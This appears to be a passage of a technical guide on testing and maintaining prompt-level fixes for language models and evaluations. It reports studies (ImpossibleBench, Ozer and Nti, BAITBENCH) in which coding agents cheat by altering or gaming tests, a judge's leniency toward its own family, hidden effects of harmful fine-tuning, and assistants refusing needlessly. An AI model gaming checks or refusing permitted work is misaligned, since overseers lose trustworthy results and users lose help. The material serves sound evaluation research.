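| Delay | Median time and the slowest 5% | Time until the customer has a complete answer |
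| Weaker adherence to other instructions | Compliance with each instruction where it applies | Checking the order before promising a refund |

Quality measures should use the final result wherever possible. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) concludes from a review of 164 scholarly works that improvements in one part of a system often fail to improve the outcome of the whole task. For example, the shop's assistant may quote the policy more often while customers still send their headphones back too late.

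Needless refusals can make a fix look perfect. An assistant that sends every question about returns to human support will never confirm a false return period. The developer should count unanswered questions separately and include them in the total when calculating quality. In McMillan's study, some runs of Opus 4.7 returned a question instead of code, so that model's compliance rate covers only the runs that produced code. McMillan rightly reports the share of runs that produced code alongside that rate.

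The form overcorrection takes depends on the fault being fixed. A fix for wordiness overcorrects when it makes the model leave out necessary information, so a test of a length limit needs to include some questions that can't be answered properly within the limit.

A prompt change can lower the cost per reply but raise the cost per conversation. Suppose a shorter prompt or a length limit makes each reply 10% cheaper, but customers have to write again more often, so the number of replies per conversation rises by 20%. The cost per conversation then rises by 8%, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08.

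Average delay can be similarly misleading, because a few very slow runs may matter more to users than a slightly slower typical run. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort because some sessions took so long that the program seemed frozen. How a fix supplies information can also affect delay. *Deep Interaction* (2026) found that correcting a model's reasoning by giving it three rounds of earlier dialogue took 11.9% longer than editing the faulty step directly, and corrected fewer errors.

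Developers need to test separately whether a system follows its other instructions, because it can give correct answers while ignoring the rules on how to give them. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) found a weak correlation, 0.19, between following constraints and getting the content right. *Harness-IF* (2026) offers a workable method for programming agents, using rules narrow enough that the record of a run shows whether the agent followed each one, broke it or never had occasion to apply it. Recording the last category separately keeps irrelevant cases from being counted as successes. If only three of the shop's 200 test messages ask for a refund, the developer has only three chances to see whether the assistant still checks the order first, and needs to write more refund requests.

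## Retesting and removing fixes when the model changes

The tests described so far apply to a particular model version. When the provider replaces that version, a fix may stop working. Training may also have removed the fault, so the fix only adds tokens, or the new model may do better without the fix. Because the prompt stays the same, reading it won't reveal any of these changes.

### Early evidence from 2023

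*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One experiment measured how much an instruction to reason step by step improved accuracy at judging whether a number is prime and at counting the "happy" numbers in a range. A number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits leads to 1.

| Gain from the instruction, in points | March 2023 | June 2023 |
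| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, prime numbers | +24.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4, happy numbers | +56.6 | +3.2 |
| GPT-3.5, prime numbers | −0.9 | +15.8 |
| GPT-3.5, happy numbers | −1.6 | +20.6 |

Within three months, the same instruction had stopped helping GPT-4 and started helping the other model. GPT-4's average reply about primes shrank from 638 characters to 4, so the June version was skipping the reasoning steps. It called almost every number composite and was right about half the time, because half the numbers tested were prime.

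Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested four prompts for detecting toxic comments on five versions of GPT-3.5. They counted a move from any version to any later one as a possible update, and accuracy fell in 58.8% of the 80 cases. Many of those moves skip a version. Between successive versions, accuracy fell in 16 of 32 cases according to their figures, so an update was about as likely to hurt a prompt as to help it.

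The best wording changed too. On one of the two datasets, a detailed instruction beat the other prompts on four versions but trailed a prompt with two examples by 8.7 points on the fifth. But that dataset is a poor test of detection because only 41 of its 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that labeled every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, more than any prompt in the study.

### Fixed versions and silent updates

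A developer can avoid some surprises by requesting an exact model version. In 2023 the name gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to whichever version OpenAI was then serving, while gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 meant one particular version. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* has developers change claude-fable-5-1 to claude-fable-5-2 in their own code, so they decide when to switch. But requesting an exact version only postpones retesting, because providers retire old models. Of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested, OpenAI had already scheduled four for deprecation in 2024.

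An API name that doesn't specify the version can hide large changes in the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared results for ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025 under the same API name. In August the model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. The August figures came from the benchmark's original tests, so a difference in method could have contributed, but it seems unlikely to be the main cause because GPT-4o's results were about the same in both rounds.

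To catch such changes, the shop can rerun a fixed set of messages on a schedule. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first comparing the unchanged model with itself, as in the repeated baseline runs described earlier. The tester then uses the same questions for later samples and reports the smallest shift the test could detect. In Kaplan's experiments on two small models, most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so adding questions improved precision more than a better LLM judge would have.

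A single overall score can miss a change. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found clear shifts in two while the overall score did not move.

The reasoning setting also affects what the test can detect. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even when three quarters of the training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. This experiment changed a small model deliberately and did not test a provider's update, but it is a good reason to run drift checks at the reasoning setting customers get.

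False alarms add up over repeated checks. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, weekly checks have a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring a second, independent run to confirm each alarm lowers that chance to about 12%.

### Claude Code's shorter prompt

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), published on 24 July, reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". It describes several kinds of instruction that the company removed, moved or replaced:

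| Old instruction | Replacement |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed rules, such as writing no comments by default and no planning documents unless the user asks | "Write code that reads like the surrounding code" |
| Examples of how to use tools | Clearer tool parameters, such as a status that can only be pending, in progress or completed |
| Detailed guidance on code review and verification in every request | Skills that the model loads when it needs them |
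| Tool instructions repeated in the system prompt | One set of instructions, in the tool's description |

According to Anthropic, the rule on code comments suited older models, whose comments were often wrong, and the company accepted that the rule would sometimes give bad results. Newer models can judge when complex code needs a longer explanation. Anthropic also found that examples narrowed what the newer models tried.

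In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic describes a similar problem with an instruction to always verify changes to a user interface. It was right for most changes but excessive for a quick text correction. The model still receives an instruction in the 10% of cases where it is wrong, even if it is right in the other 90%. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports a stronger version of this effect, in which verification instructions written for earlier models make Opus 5 check its work too much.

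The 80% figure covers only the system prompt. Some of the text moved into skills and tool descriptions, so the total context shrinks by less when the model loads them. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* captured the prompts from outside Anthropic and found that the one for Opus 4.8 had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830 with memory on (a 69% cut) and 514 with it off (81%). Anthropic's figure may therefore refer to a setup without memory.

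Anthropic was reporting on its own product and doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how large a loss they could have detected, so "no measurable loss" is weaker evidence than a non-inferiority result. Coding scores also don't cover everything a system prompt is for. They may not show whether the agent leaves unwanted files behind, annoys its users or, once in several thousand sessions, deletes something it should have kept. When asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt change improves the output, Wu told Willison, "We don't have complete confidence". She said the team was still building tests of behaviour from users' complaints.

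In its advice for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, OpenAI similarly reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66% in a sample of internal tests of coding agents. The conclusion is more credible because two companies reached it, but both were testing their own models, mainly on programming. These figures don't show that the shop's assistant, which answers customers about returns, would do as well with a shorter prompt.

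### Prompt debt

Long system prompts usually grow one correction at a time. *Avoiding Prompt Debt & Other Context Failures* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), the abstract of a talk by Drew Breunig, uses "prompt debt" to describe the one-line hotfixes and increasingly severe warnings that build up into a brittle prompt "overfit to an aging model". The term resembles "technical debt", which programmers use for shortcuts that make later changes harder.

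Each line in a prompt may have been reasonable when someone added it. Suppose a shop's assistant promised refunds too readily, so the developer wrote "Check the order first". When that failed, a colleague added "ALWAYS check the order first", and later "NEVER mention refunds before checking the order". A new model may obey the last line so strictly that it won't tell a customer whether the shop gives refunds at all.

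Old corrections can also conflict. When Anthropic read records of its staff using Claude Code, it found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", which came from different parts of the context. Anthropic says Claude usually works out what the user wants, but has to think more carefully.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against carrying over every instruction from an older prompt, because old instructions can add noise or make answers mechanical. It recommends keeping words such as "always" and "never" for requirements that hold in every case, such as safety rules and required output fields. For judgement calls, it suggests rules that state when to do something.

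Claude Code's prompt had already changed in this direction in 2025. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compared the prompt before and after the release of Sonnet 4.5. A limit of four lines per answer became a general description of a concise reply, and about ten lines on coding conventions disappeared. Meanwhile, the rules for Git grew from one line to a list that forbids destructive commands unless the user asks for them. This makes sense because users can easily delete a clumsy comment but may not be able to recover lost work.

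The comparison suggests that training had made the deleted lines unnecessary, though only a test without them could show that. One deleted line banned code comments. Anthropic seems to have brought that rule back, since Product Compass found that the 2026 prompts for Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 include an instruction not to write comments. A developer who deletes a fix should therefore keep its test cases.

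### How regression tests age

A regression test is a fixed set of cases that the developer reruns after each change to check that what worked before still works. In ordinary software, one failed case usually indicates a bug, but almost every language model update changes the results of some cases. Ma and colleagues found that 10.9% of classifications went from right to wrong, and that nearly 88% of the updates that raised overall accuracy still broke at least one case.

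They recommend setting a separate threshold for each group of similar cases instead. In their set of discussions from GitHub, a code-sharing site, 42.5% were toxic, but these accounted for 90% of the newly wrong answers. The shop could group its cases into wrong return periods, opened packaging and gift receipts, and set a maximum acceptable rise in failures for each.

A test set built from the old model's failures gives a new model an unfair advantage. Suppose each model fails on 10% of all messages, and their failures are unrelated. If the developer has collected 100 messages that the old model always got wrong, the new model will fail on only about 10 of them. This looks like a large improvement, but the new model is no better overall. The set is mostly missing the new model's typical failures because nobody had seen them when the developer wrote it.

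Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, show how much such failures can differ between models. They edited prompts until Mistral-7B misread a source or made claims the source did not support. They then compared Mistral-7B with four other models on 200 of these prompts, using an LLM judge to score the severity of each answer's errors from 0 to 100.

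Between 107 and 114 prompts caused a severe error (a score of at least 80) in each of the five models, so the set was about equally hard for all of them. But only 20 prompts caused severe errors in all five, and 33 did so in exactly one. If the models' failures had been unrelated, about 11 prompts would have caused severe errors in all five. A severe error in one model was therefore weak evidence that the same prompt would cause one in another.

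The models were mostly small and older, and the judge was also a small model. Some of the edits made the questions unfair. An expert checked 50 prompts and found only 35 that could be answered from the source and did not ask for information beyond it. The experiment also compared different models, and successive versions of one model probably share more of their failures. Still, a stable average on an old test set can't show that a new model fails on the same cases as the old one.

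Old regression tests are still useful for detecting faults that return, but the test set also needs new cases, including a fresh random sample of real conversations and the failures that testers find on the new model.

### Testing an upgrade

Providers' advice on how much to retest varies by release. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests re-evaluating which instructions, tools and guardrails the new model still needs. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that Fable 5 prompts should perform well without changes, apart from a few differences in behaviour.

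Prompt fixes need retesting even when the model's version number changes only slightly. Fable 5.1 usually obeyed a line such as "answer directly without deliberating". In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 kept thinking despite such a line, except at the lowest setting for effort, which controls how deeply the model reasons. Thinking tokens count towards the limit on a reply's length, so a request with a low limit may now end before the model writes any text. Anthropic advises deleting the line and lowering the effort setting.

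For the shop, an upgrade test would consist of these runs on the same messages:

| Run | What it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Old model, old prompt | Current performance |
| New model, old prompt | The effect of changing only the model |
| New model, minimal prompt | Which faults the new model still has |
| New model, old prompt without one fix, repeated for each fix | Whether each fix still helps |

The minimal prompt contains the assistant's role, the facts it needs and firm rules such as the limit on refunds, but no corrections for past behaviour. Testing 12 fixes takes 15 sets of runs, or 3,000 replies if each set covers 200 messages.

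The developer should set the effort level explicitly in every run. Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Fable 5.2 to high, so switching between them without specifying the level changes both the model and the effort. Anthropic also tells developers to rerun their own evaluations at several effort levels and remeasure cost and latency.

Suppose the sentence that tells the assistant to correct customers gives these results, in invented figures, without the sentence and with it:

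| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirms a false statement | 20% → 9% | 3% → 2% |
| "Corrects" a true statement | 1% → 1% | 1% → 4% |
| Wrong replies per 1,000 customers, 50 of whom misstate the policy | 20 → 14 | 11 → 39 |

With the sentence, the new model still confirms fewer false statements than the old one did, so the upgrade would look like a success if the shop tested only the target behaviour. But the sentence now causes 28 more wrong replies per 1,000 customers than it prevents, so the shop should remove it for this model.

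Removing fixes one at a time can't reveal that two lines prevent the same fault, as the earlier ablations showed, but the run with the minimal prompt can help. If a fault returns only in that run, the old prompt probably contains several lines that each prevent it. The developer can add each line back to the minimal prompt on its own until one prevents the fault. The resulting prompt then needs its own test on messages that weren't used to make these choices.

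As explained earlier, 200 clean replies are too few to justify removing an instruction that guards against a rare and serious fault, such as an unauthorised refund. The developer should keep the instruction unless a much larger test shows that the new model doesn't need it.

A line that helps only one model should go only to that model. Anthropic adopted this rule for Claude Code after withdrawing the April 2026 length limit, and Wu told Willison that each model now has its own system prompt. Older models still receive the full version of the prompt. The shop's harness can keep the common text in one file and add a short file for each model, chosen by the model's exact version name. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is organised similarly, with general techniques on one page and a separate guide for each model.

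### Gradual release and reversal

Real customers will write things that the test messages didn't contain, so the shop should give the new model and prompt to a small, random share of them first. Each customer should stay with one version throughout a conversation. This makes the comparison clearer and prevents errors with some models. On Fable 5.2, for example, a request fails if the harness changes the system prompt mid-conversation and then sends back the model's earlier thinking.

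The first stage has to last long enough to detect a problem, and a day without complaints is weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a day and uses the new version for 5% of them. If the customer misstates the policy in 4% of conversations, the new version handles about 20 such cases a day. Detecting a rise in false confirmations from 9% to 18% with 80% power takes about 220 cases for each version, so the first stage has to last about 11 days.

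The developer should set the conditions for reversal before the release begins, as with any decision rule. The shop's could be these:

- Return to the old version at once after any refund above the limit without approval.
- Return if the rate of false confirmations or unanswered questions exceeds its margin and a second sample confirms it.
- Stop increasing the new version's share if the cost per conversation rises by more than 15%.

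A rollback should restore the old model and its old prompt together, because the shortened prompt may not work on the old model. Teams should also rehearse the rollback. Fable 5.1 can't read the thinking that Fable 5.2 produced, so a conversation that moves back continues without it, which can make the next reply slower and more expensive. It may be better to let current conversations finish on the new version, unless its fault is dangerous.

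### A record for each fix

These tests are much easier if someone wrote down why each line is in the prompt. Ma and colleagues recommend tracking the versions of the prompt and the model together. Anthropic does part of this publicly for its consumer apps. Willison (2026) notes that it keeps a page of system prompts for each model, and that the Haiku 4.5 page has versions from October 2025 and January 2026. The model's name alone therefore wouldn't show which prompt a customer's conversation had used.

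The shop's record for its correction sentence might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Stop the assistant confirming false statements about the returns policy |
| Wording and date | The exact sentence, and the day it went live |
| Models | The one version on which it passed |
| Evidence | 200 pairs of replies, 11 points fewer failures (95% interval 5.5 to 16.5) |
| Known costs | 6 of 160 earlier passes became failures |
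| Test cases | Where to find them, and which are still unseen |
| Owner | The person who approves changes |
| Review date | The next model change, or six months from now |
| Condition for removal | No useful gain in an ablation on the current model |

The owner matters because anyone can add a line to a prompt, but few people will risk deleting one that a colleague wrote. Claude Code's system prompt has a code owner who must approve every change. The review date also covers changes outside the model, such as a new returns policy that can make a fix obsolete. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) describes both models and products as moving targets that prompts have to accommodate.

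For an old prompt that has no such records, Product Compass suggests keeping the constraints, putting a date on adjustments made for a particular model, and deleting instructions that only helped a weaker model do the work. The deletions still need to be tested. If nobody remembers what a line was for, the developer can search old complaints and the prompt's edit history for the fault it addressed, then add cases of that fault to the ablation.

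## Using a prompt-level fix in an evaluation

Researchers who publish benchmarks and companies that choose between models also have to decide what text goes around their test questions. A prompt-level fix can be part of the system under test, where it changes the behaviour. For example, an evaluator might tell every agent not to cheat and then count how often each one does. A fix can also be part of the measuring instrument, where it changes only the measurement, as when an evaluator tells an LLM judge (a language model that grades the outputs) to ignore their length.

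### Scores for a model and its context

Suppose an evaluator runs two models on the same cases, with and without one added instruction, and gets these failure rates (invented figures):

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 30% | 5% |
| Model B | 15% | 14% |

Model A is the better choice for a company that will deploy the instruction and the worse one for a company that won't. Averaging the columns gives 17.5% for A and 14.5% for B, but that describes a world in which exactly half of all use includes the instruction. If a share s of use includes it, the failure rates in percent are:

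A: 30 − 25s

B: 15 − s

The overall rates are equal when s is 0.625, so A has the lower rate only if more than 62.5% of use includes the instruction. An evaluator rarely knows that share. Publishing both columns lets each reader use the one that matches their own system.

The rest of the context has to match too. In the hiring study, racial gaps appeared when researchers added a company's text, although the anti-bias instructions stayed the same. The harness can also change a score. Cursor reran SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in a stricter harness that closed off ways for answers to leak to the model. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than 1 point, Opus 4.8's by 14.1 points and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, by 20.7 points. These are a vendor's own tests, though its own model's score fell the most.

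### Instructions against cheating on tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how much an instruction's wording affects cheating by programming agents. It altered the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. An agent that follows the specification must fail these tests, so every pass counts as cheating.

ImpossibleBench tried four prompts on 103 algorithm problems whose tests had been altered to conflict with the specification. All four told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest also asked it to pass them all, and the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the specification. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the problems with either of the two loosest prompts. With the strictest, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. The four prompts made no significant difference on the unaltered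 problems, so a test of ordinary performance would not have revealed their different effects on cheating.

On tasks from real software projects, strict wording reduced cheating much less. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks with a strict prompt and 66% with a looser one. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% and 55%, respectively. These tasks also used a more elaborate harness, so the kind of task may not fully explain the smaller effect.

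Zhong and colleagues then gave agents a way to stop and flag a faulty task for a human. GPT-5's rate on the software tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the option helped Opus 4.1 much less. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had similar rates without the option, so adding it created a large gap between them.

The benchmark's main results come from the strictest prompt, which the researchers chose after extensive work to minimise cheating. Looser instructions would probably give higher cheating rates. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark and removed 54 of 348 software tasks in one version and 66 of 348 in the other because the altered test files were broken. An agent is unlikely to pass a broken test even by cheating, so these tasks probably made the original rates too low.

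In a follow-up with newer models, Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. Half of the original runs included a note that a human auditor would review every file change. In later runs without that note, they added guidance to follow the specification if a test contradicted it, leave that test failing and report the conflict. The table shows how often each model cheated, with 60 runs per cell in the first two columns and 40 in the last:

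| Model | Original prompt | With the auditor note | With the priority guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Two real models showed the hypothetical reversal. Kimi cheated 28 percentage points more often than DeepSeek under the original prompt and 20 points less often with the auditor note. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the 20-point difference is 2.5 to 37.5. The reversal needs a repeat because this is one of 21 possible pairs and Ozer and Nti added Kimi after their registered experiment.

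The seven models' scores ranged from 0% to 100% with the original prompt, but all seven were perfect with the priority guidance. According to Ozer and Nti, the original prompt gave a goal (passing all the tests) and a rule (following the specification) without saying which came first. The original scores therefore show how each model resolves an ambiguous instruction. This is useful because operators can't foresee every conflict, but it does not mean that five of the models were unable to comply. The perfect result is also exploratory, and it comes from 20 easy tasks repeated 14 times each, which is much weaker evidence than 280 different tasks.

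Other 2026 studies found smaller effects. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), forbidding five models to cheat at games lowered each model's cheating rate, but never to zero. The experiment drew at random from three paraphrases of each instruction, so the finding doesn't depend on a single wording.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven agents to build predictive models from data containing a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. A rule against such shortcuts lowered the average cheating rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51% to 59%. Each rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so GPT-5.4 clearly cheated less with the rule, but DeepSeek's increase could be due to chance.

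In an early experiment by Prasad and colleagues, an instruction to keep a log removed cheating in a small sample. When they later asked agents to judge whether each experiment was valid as they logged it, the cheating rate was 56.3%, compared with 55.6% without that request. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall rate, 20.8%, but it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it recorded any, the rate was 46.8%.

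### One prompt or many

An evaluator can also try many wordings of the same instruction. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with an average of about 200 paraphrases per task for 25 of them. On one task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one wording and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's performance by an average of 28% and raised a larger one's by 46%.

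They recommend the average over paraphrases for someone who builds a model for many users, because nobody can predict how those users will phrase their requests. They recommend the best result for someone who is choosing a model for one product and can tune the prompt. On one of the benchmarks, LLaMA-based models matched T5-based models when each used its best prompt, but scored lower on average.

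The best result from any tuned prompt needs confirmation on new cases. This is especially true here because Mizrahi and colleagues compared about 200 wordings per task on only 100 examples each. Their examples of reversed rankings are also extreme, since 200 wordings give 19,900 pairs to choose from.

To test a fix this way, the evaluator varies the surrounding prompt and compares each version with and without the fix:

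average effect = (1/n) × Σ (score of prompt i with the fix − score of prompt i without it)

The spread of the n differences shows how much the gain depends on the surrounding text. The shop from the earlier examples needs only the result for its one system prompt, but a benchmark used to draw conclusions about models in general needs the average.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. A new wording can lead the model to phrase a correct answer differently, which an exact-match grader like HotpotQA's then rejects. They tested seven models with 12 wordings and compared such rigid methods with an LLM judge that had the correct answer. These are the average correlations between model rankings under different wordings, where 1 means the same order every time:

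| Benchmark, same four models | Rigid scoring | LLM judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With all seven models, the judge's correlations rise to about 0.9 or higher, partly because the three added models are commercial and generally score well above the others. A change of wording seldom moves a weak model past a strong one. The best support for the argument is that rankings were stable even without a judge on a mathematics benchmark whose scoring software recognised equivalent answers.

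GPQA Diamond is a harder case for the argument. When people graded one model's answers to 50 of its questions, the model was right under some of the 12 wordings and wrong under others on 48% of the questions. This fits the earlier experiment by Meincke and colleagues, in which politeness changed the answers to individual questions but hardly moved the average.

The reply by Hua and colleagues also concerns neutral rephrasing, not instructions meant to change behaviour. ImpossibleBench detects cheating by running the tests, so rigid answer matching can't explain why GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%.

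Small changes in score can produce large changes in rank, so both sides can be right about neutral wording. On *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public services, changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by 0.034, while the 15 models' scores spanned 0.242. Some models still moved up to seven places, because many in the middle had nearly equal scores. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), correcting the test procedure reduced but did not eliminate the effect of prompts on rankings. Scores with intervals are therefore more informative than ranks.

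Evaluators also need to put the same effort into tuning each model's prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that using the best-performing prompt changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. *One prompt is not enough* (2026), which covers models that turn text into vectors for searching, simulated a ranking in which one model had its best prompt and the others kept the default. This changed the model's position, and a developer could choose such a prompt in good faith.

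### Instructions for an LLM judge

An instruction to correct an LLM judge's bias is a prompt-level fix, since it changes the judge's context, and it needs a test. Such instructions commonly target three biases. Position bias is the judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or last, an effect that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at up to 10–15 points. Length bias is the tendency to score longer answers higher even when the extra content brings no real improvement (*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, 2026). Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own responses (*Beyond the Surface*, 2025).

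To test for position bias, the evaluator shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Suppose 200 pairs give these results before and after adding an instruction to ignore the order (invented figures):

| | Same answer wins in both orders | First position wins both times | Second position wins both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the instruction | 140 | 48 | 12 |
| With the instruction | 150 | 26 | 24 |

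The instruction removed nearly all of the preference for the first position, but a quarter of the verdicts still depend on the order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends judging every pair in both orders and counting inconsistent verdicts as ties. This doubles the number of judgments, but the harness can enforce it, and it cancels any advantage of position whether or not the judge follows the instruction.

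To test for length bias, the evaluator can pad good answers with repetition and check that the judge doesn't score the padded versions higher. Swapping the order of the answers can't detect this bias, because a judge that always picks the longer answer will pick the same one in either order. The test also needs pairs in which the longer answer contains a necessary step that the shorter one omits. Without them, the test wouldn't show whether an instruction to penalise length had made the judge prefer incomplete answers. The guide's alternative is to cut all answers to a fixed length, but this can remove the part that the customer needed.

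Telling a judge to penalise length is especially risky when the evaluator is testing a fix for wordiness. The judge will reward the fix for making replies shorter, even if customers no longer get a full answer. It is better to count the words in code and ask the judge only whether the reply is complete.

Self-preference is harder to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains, a model may rate its own text higher simply because the text is better. Prasad and colleagues dealt with this by comparing two judges on the same runs, using models from neither judge's family as a reference:

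leniency = (rate of judge 1 − rate of judge 2, on judge 1's family) − (the same difference on other families)

Suppose judge 1 reports cheating in 40% of its own family's runs and judge 2 reports it in 50% of the same runs. On runs by models from neither family, they report 45% and 49%. Judge 1 is 10 points lower than judge 2 on the first set and 4 points lower on the second, so it reports 6 points less cheating in its own family than expected from its general leniency. In BAITBENCH, this difference was 0.8 points for the Claude judge and 2.5 for the GPT judge, in opposite directions, and neither differed significantly from zero. The method can't detect a bias that both judges share, so the researchers also used a judge from a third family. It reported cheating in 59.5% of runs, close to the original judges' 57.1%.

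Each judge needs to be checked against human labels in each domain. Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models the same prompt for detecting cheating. The models detected 86–89% of cheating on the algorithm problems, but on the software projects Claude Sonnet 4 detected only 42–50% and Opus 4 57–65%. The two judges in BAITBENCH agreed well overall, but much less on a task where the data contained no real pattern: one reported cheating in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

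The labels should cover replies with and without the fix, because a fix can change the judge's error rate. Suppose the shop's correction sentence lowers the true failure rate from 20% to 15% and also makes replies quote the policy more often. If the judge is more likely to pass replies that contain a quotation, it might catch 90% of the failures without the fix but only 50% with it. Assuming the judge never fails a correct reply, the measured failure rate would drop from 18% to 7.5%, an improvement of 10.5 points when the true improvement is 5.

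There seems to be little direct evidence on whether a correction written for one judge also works on another. The nearest comparison is the earlier prompt for detecting injected instructions in essays, which is a kind of judging prompt. It worked much worse on a smaller model than on the one it was tuned for.

Rewording a judge's prompt can also change a comparison between models. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) scored four models with five paraphrases of the judging prompt. The ranking never changed on a dialogue task, but on a question-answering task 43.3% of the rank positions changed between prompts, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. Agreement with human labels was largely unaffected, so good average agreement does not guarantee a stable ranking. This finding also qualifies the result of Hua and colleagues, who varied the wording of the prompts for the models under test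 but kept the judge's prompt nearly fixed.

An evaluator who changes the judge or its prompt should repeat the bias tests and rescore the stored outputs of every system. Otherwise, part of the difference between an old score and a new one may come from the judge.

### Scoring the context instead of the behaviour

Behavioural tests are expensive, so some tools grade the context itself. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* tests a tool that scores a context from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, including clear instructions, good tool descriptions and protection against injected text. The paper's author, Fouad Bousetouane, works at ProofAgent.ai, whose harness scored both the contexts and the agents' behaviour, and ProofAI LLC supported the work. The context score is not used to calculate the behaviour score, but the same kind of LLM judge produces both, so a shared bias could make them agree.

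The study covered 300 conversations of 25 turns each, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with a poor, structured or hardened context. The hardened context added rules on refusals, escalation and confirmation.

| | Poor | Structured | Hardened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context score | 4.37 | 8.08 | 8.68 |
| Behaviour score | 3.15 | 5.49 | 5.16 |
| Critical failures per conversation | 4.11 | 1.33 | 1.56 |

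The context score correctly identified the poor context, but of the other two contexts, the one with the higher score produced slightly worse behaviour. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so this drop may be due to chance, but the improvement the score predicted did not appear. The paper describes the drop as a trade-off in which the extra rules make agents more cautious. That is plausible, but a developer would need the score to predict such side effects.

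Each criterion correlated with the behaviour it should affect, with values from 0.40 to 0.63. These correlations pool all three contexts, and nearly every criterion scored much lower in the poor one, so they may mostly reflect the difference between the poor context and the other two. Correlations within each kind of context would be more convincing.

A score for the context alone also can't show how a particular model will respond to it. The context in the opening example would receive the same score for models A and B, although the instruction repairs most of A's failures and almost none of B's. According to the paper, its score does not replace adversarial testing. The score can help a developer find contradictory instructions or a vague tool description before paying for behavioural tests.

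### What to report

Readers can apply a result only if they know its context, which published evaluations have often left out. Mizrahi and colleagues noted that the reports on GPT-4, Gemini and other well-known models omitted the instructions used in their evaluations. Evaluators who worry that published text will end up in training data can publish the instructions and keep the test questions private.

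Ozer and Nti offer a better example. They requested fixed model versions, recorded the date of every call, and released their prompts, code and transcripts. They also listed five departures from their registered plan and kept exploratory results separate. A report on any prompt-level fix should cover at least these points:

| Item | What to state |
| --- | --- |
| Text | The exact fix, its place in the context and the rest of the prompt |
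| Selection | How many wordings the developer tried, and on which cases |
| System | Exact model versions, settings, harness and dates |
| Results | Rates with and without the fix for each model and domain, with the number of cases and an interval |
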